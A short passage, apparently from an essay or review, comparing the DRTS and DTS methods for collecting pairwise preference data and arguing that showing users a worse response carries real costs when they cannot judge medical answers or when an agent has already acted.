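DRTS produced much better training data than DTS, but its pairs would cause more than seven times as much regret. Ji and colleagues argue that users can ignore the worse response. That is true of two drafts of an email, but not when a user cannot tell which of two medical answers is wrong, or when an agent has already acted.
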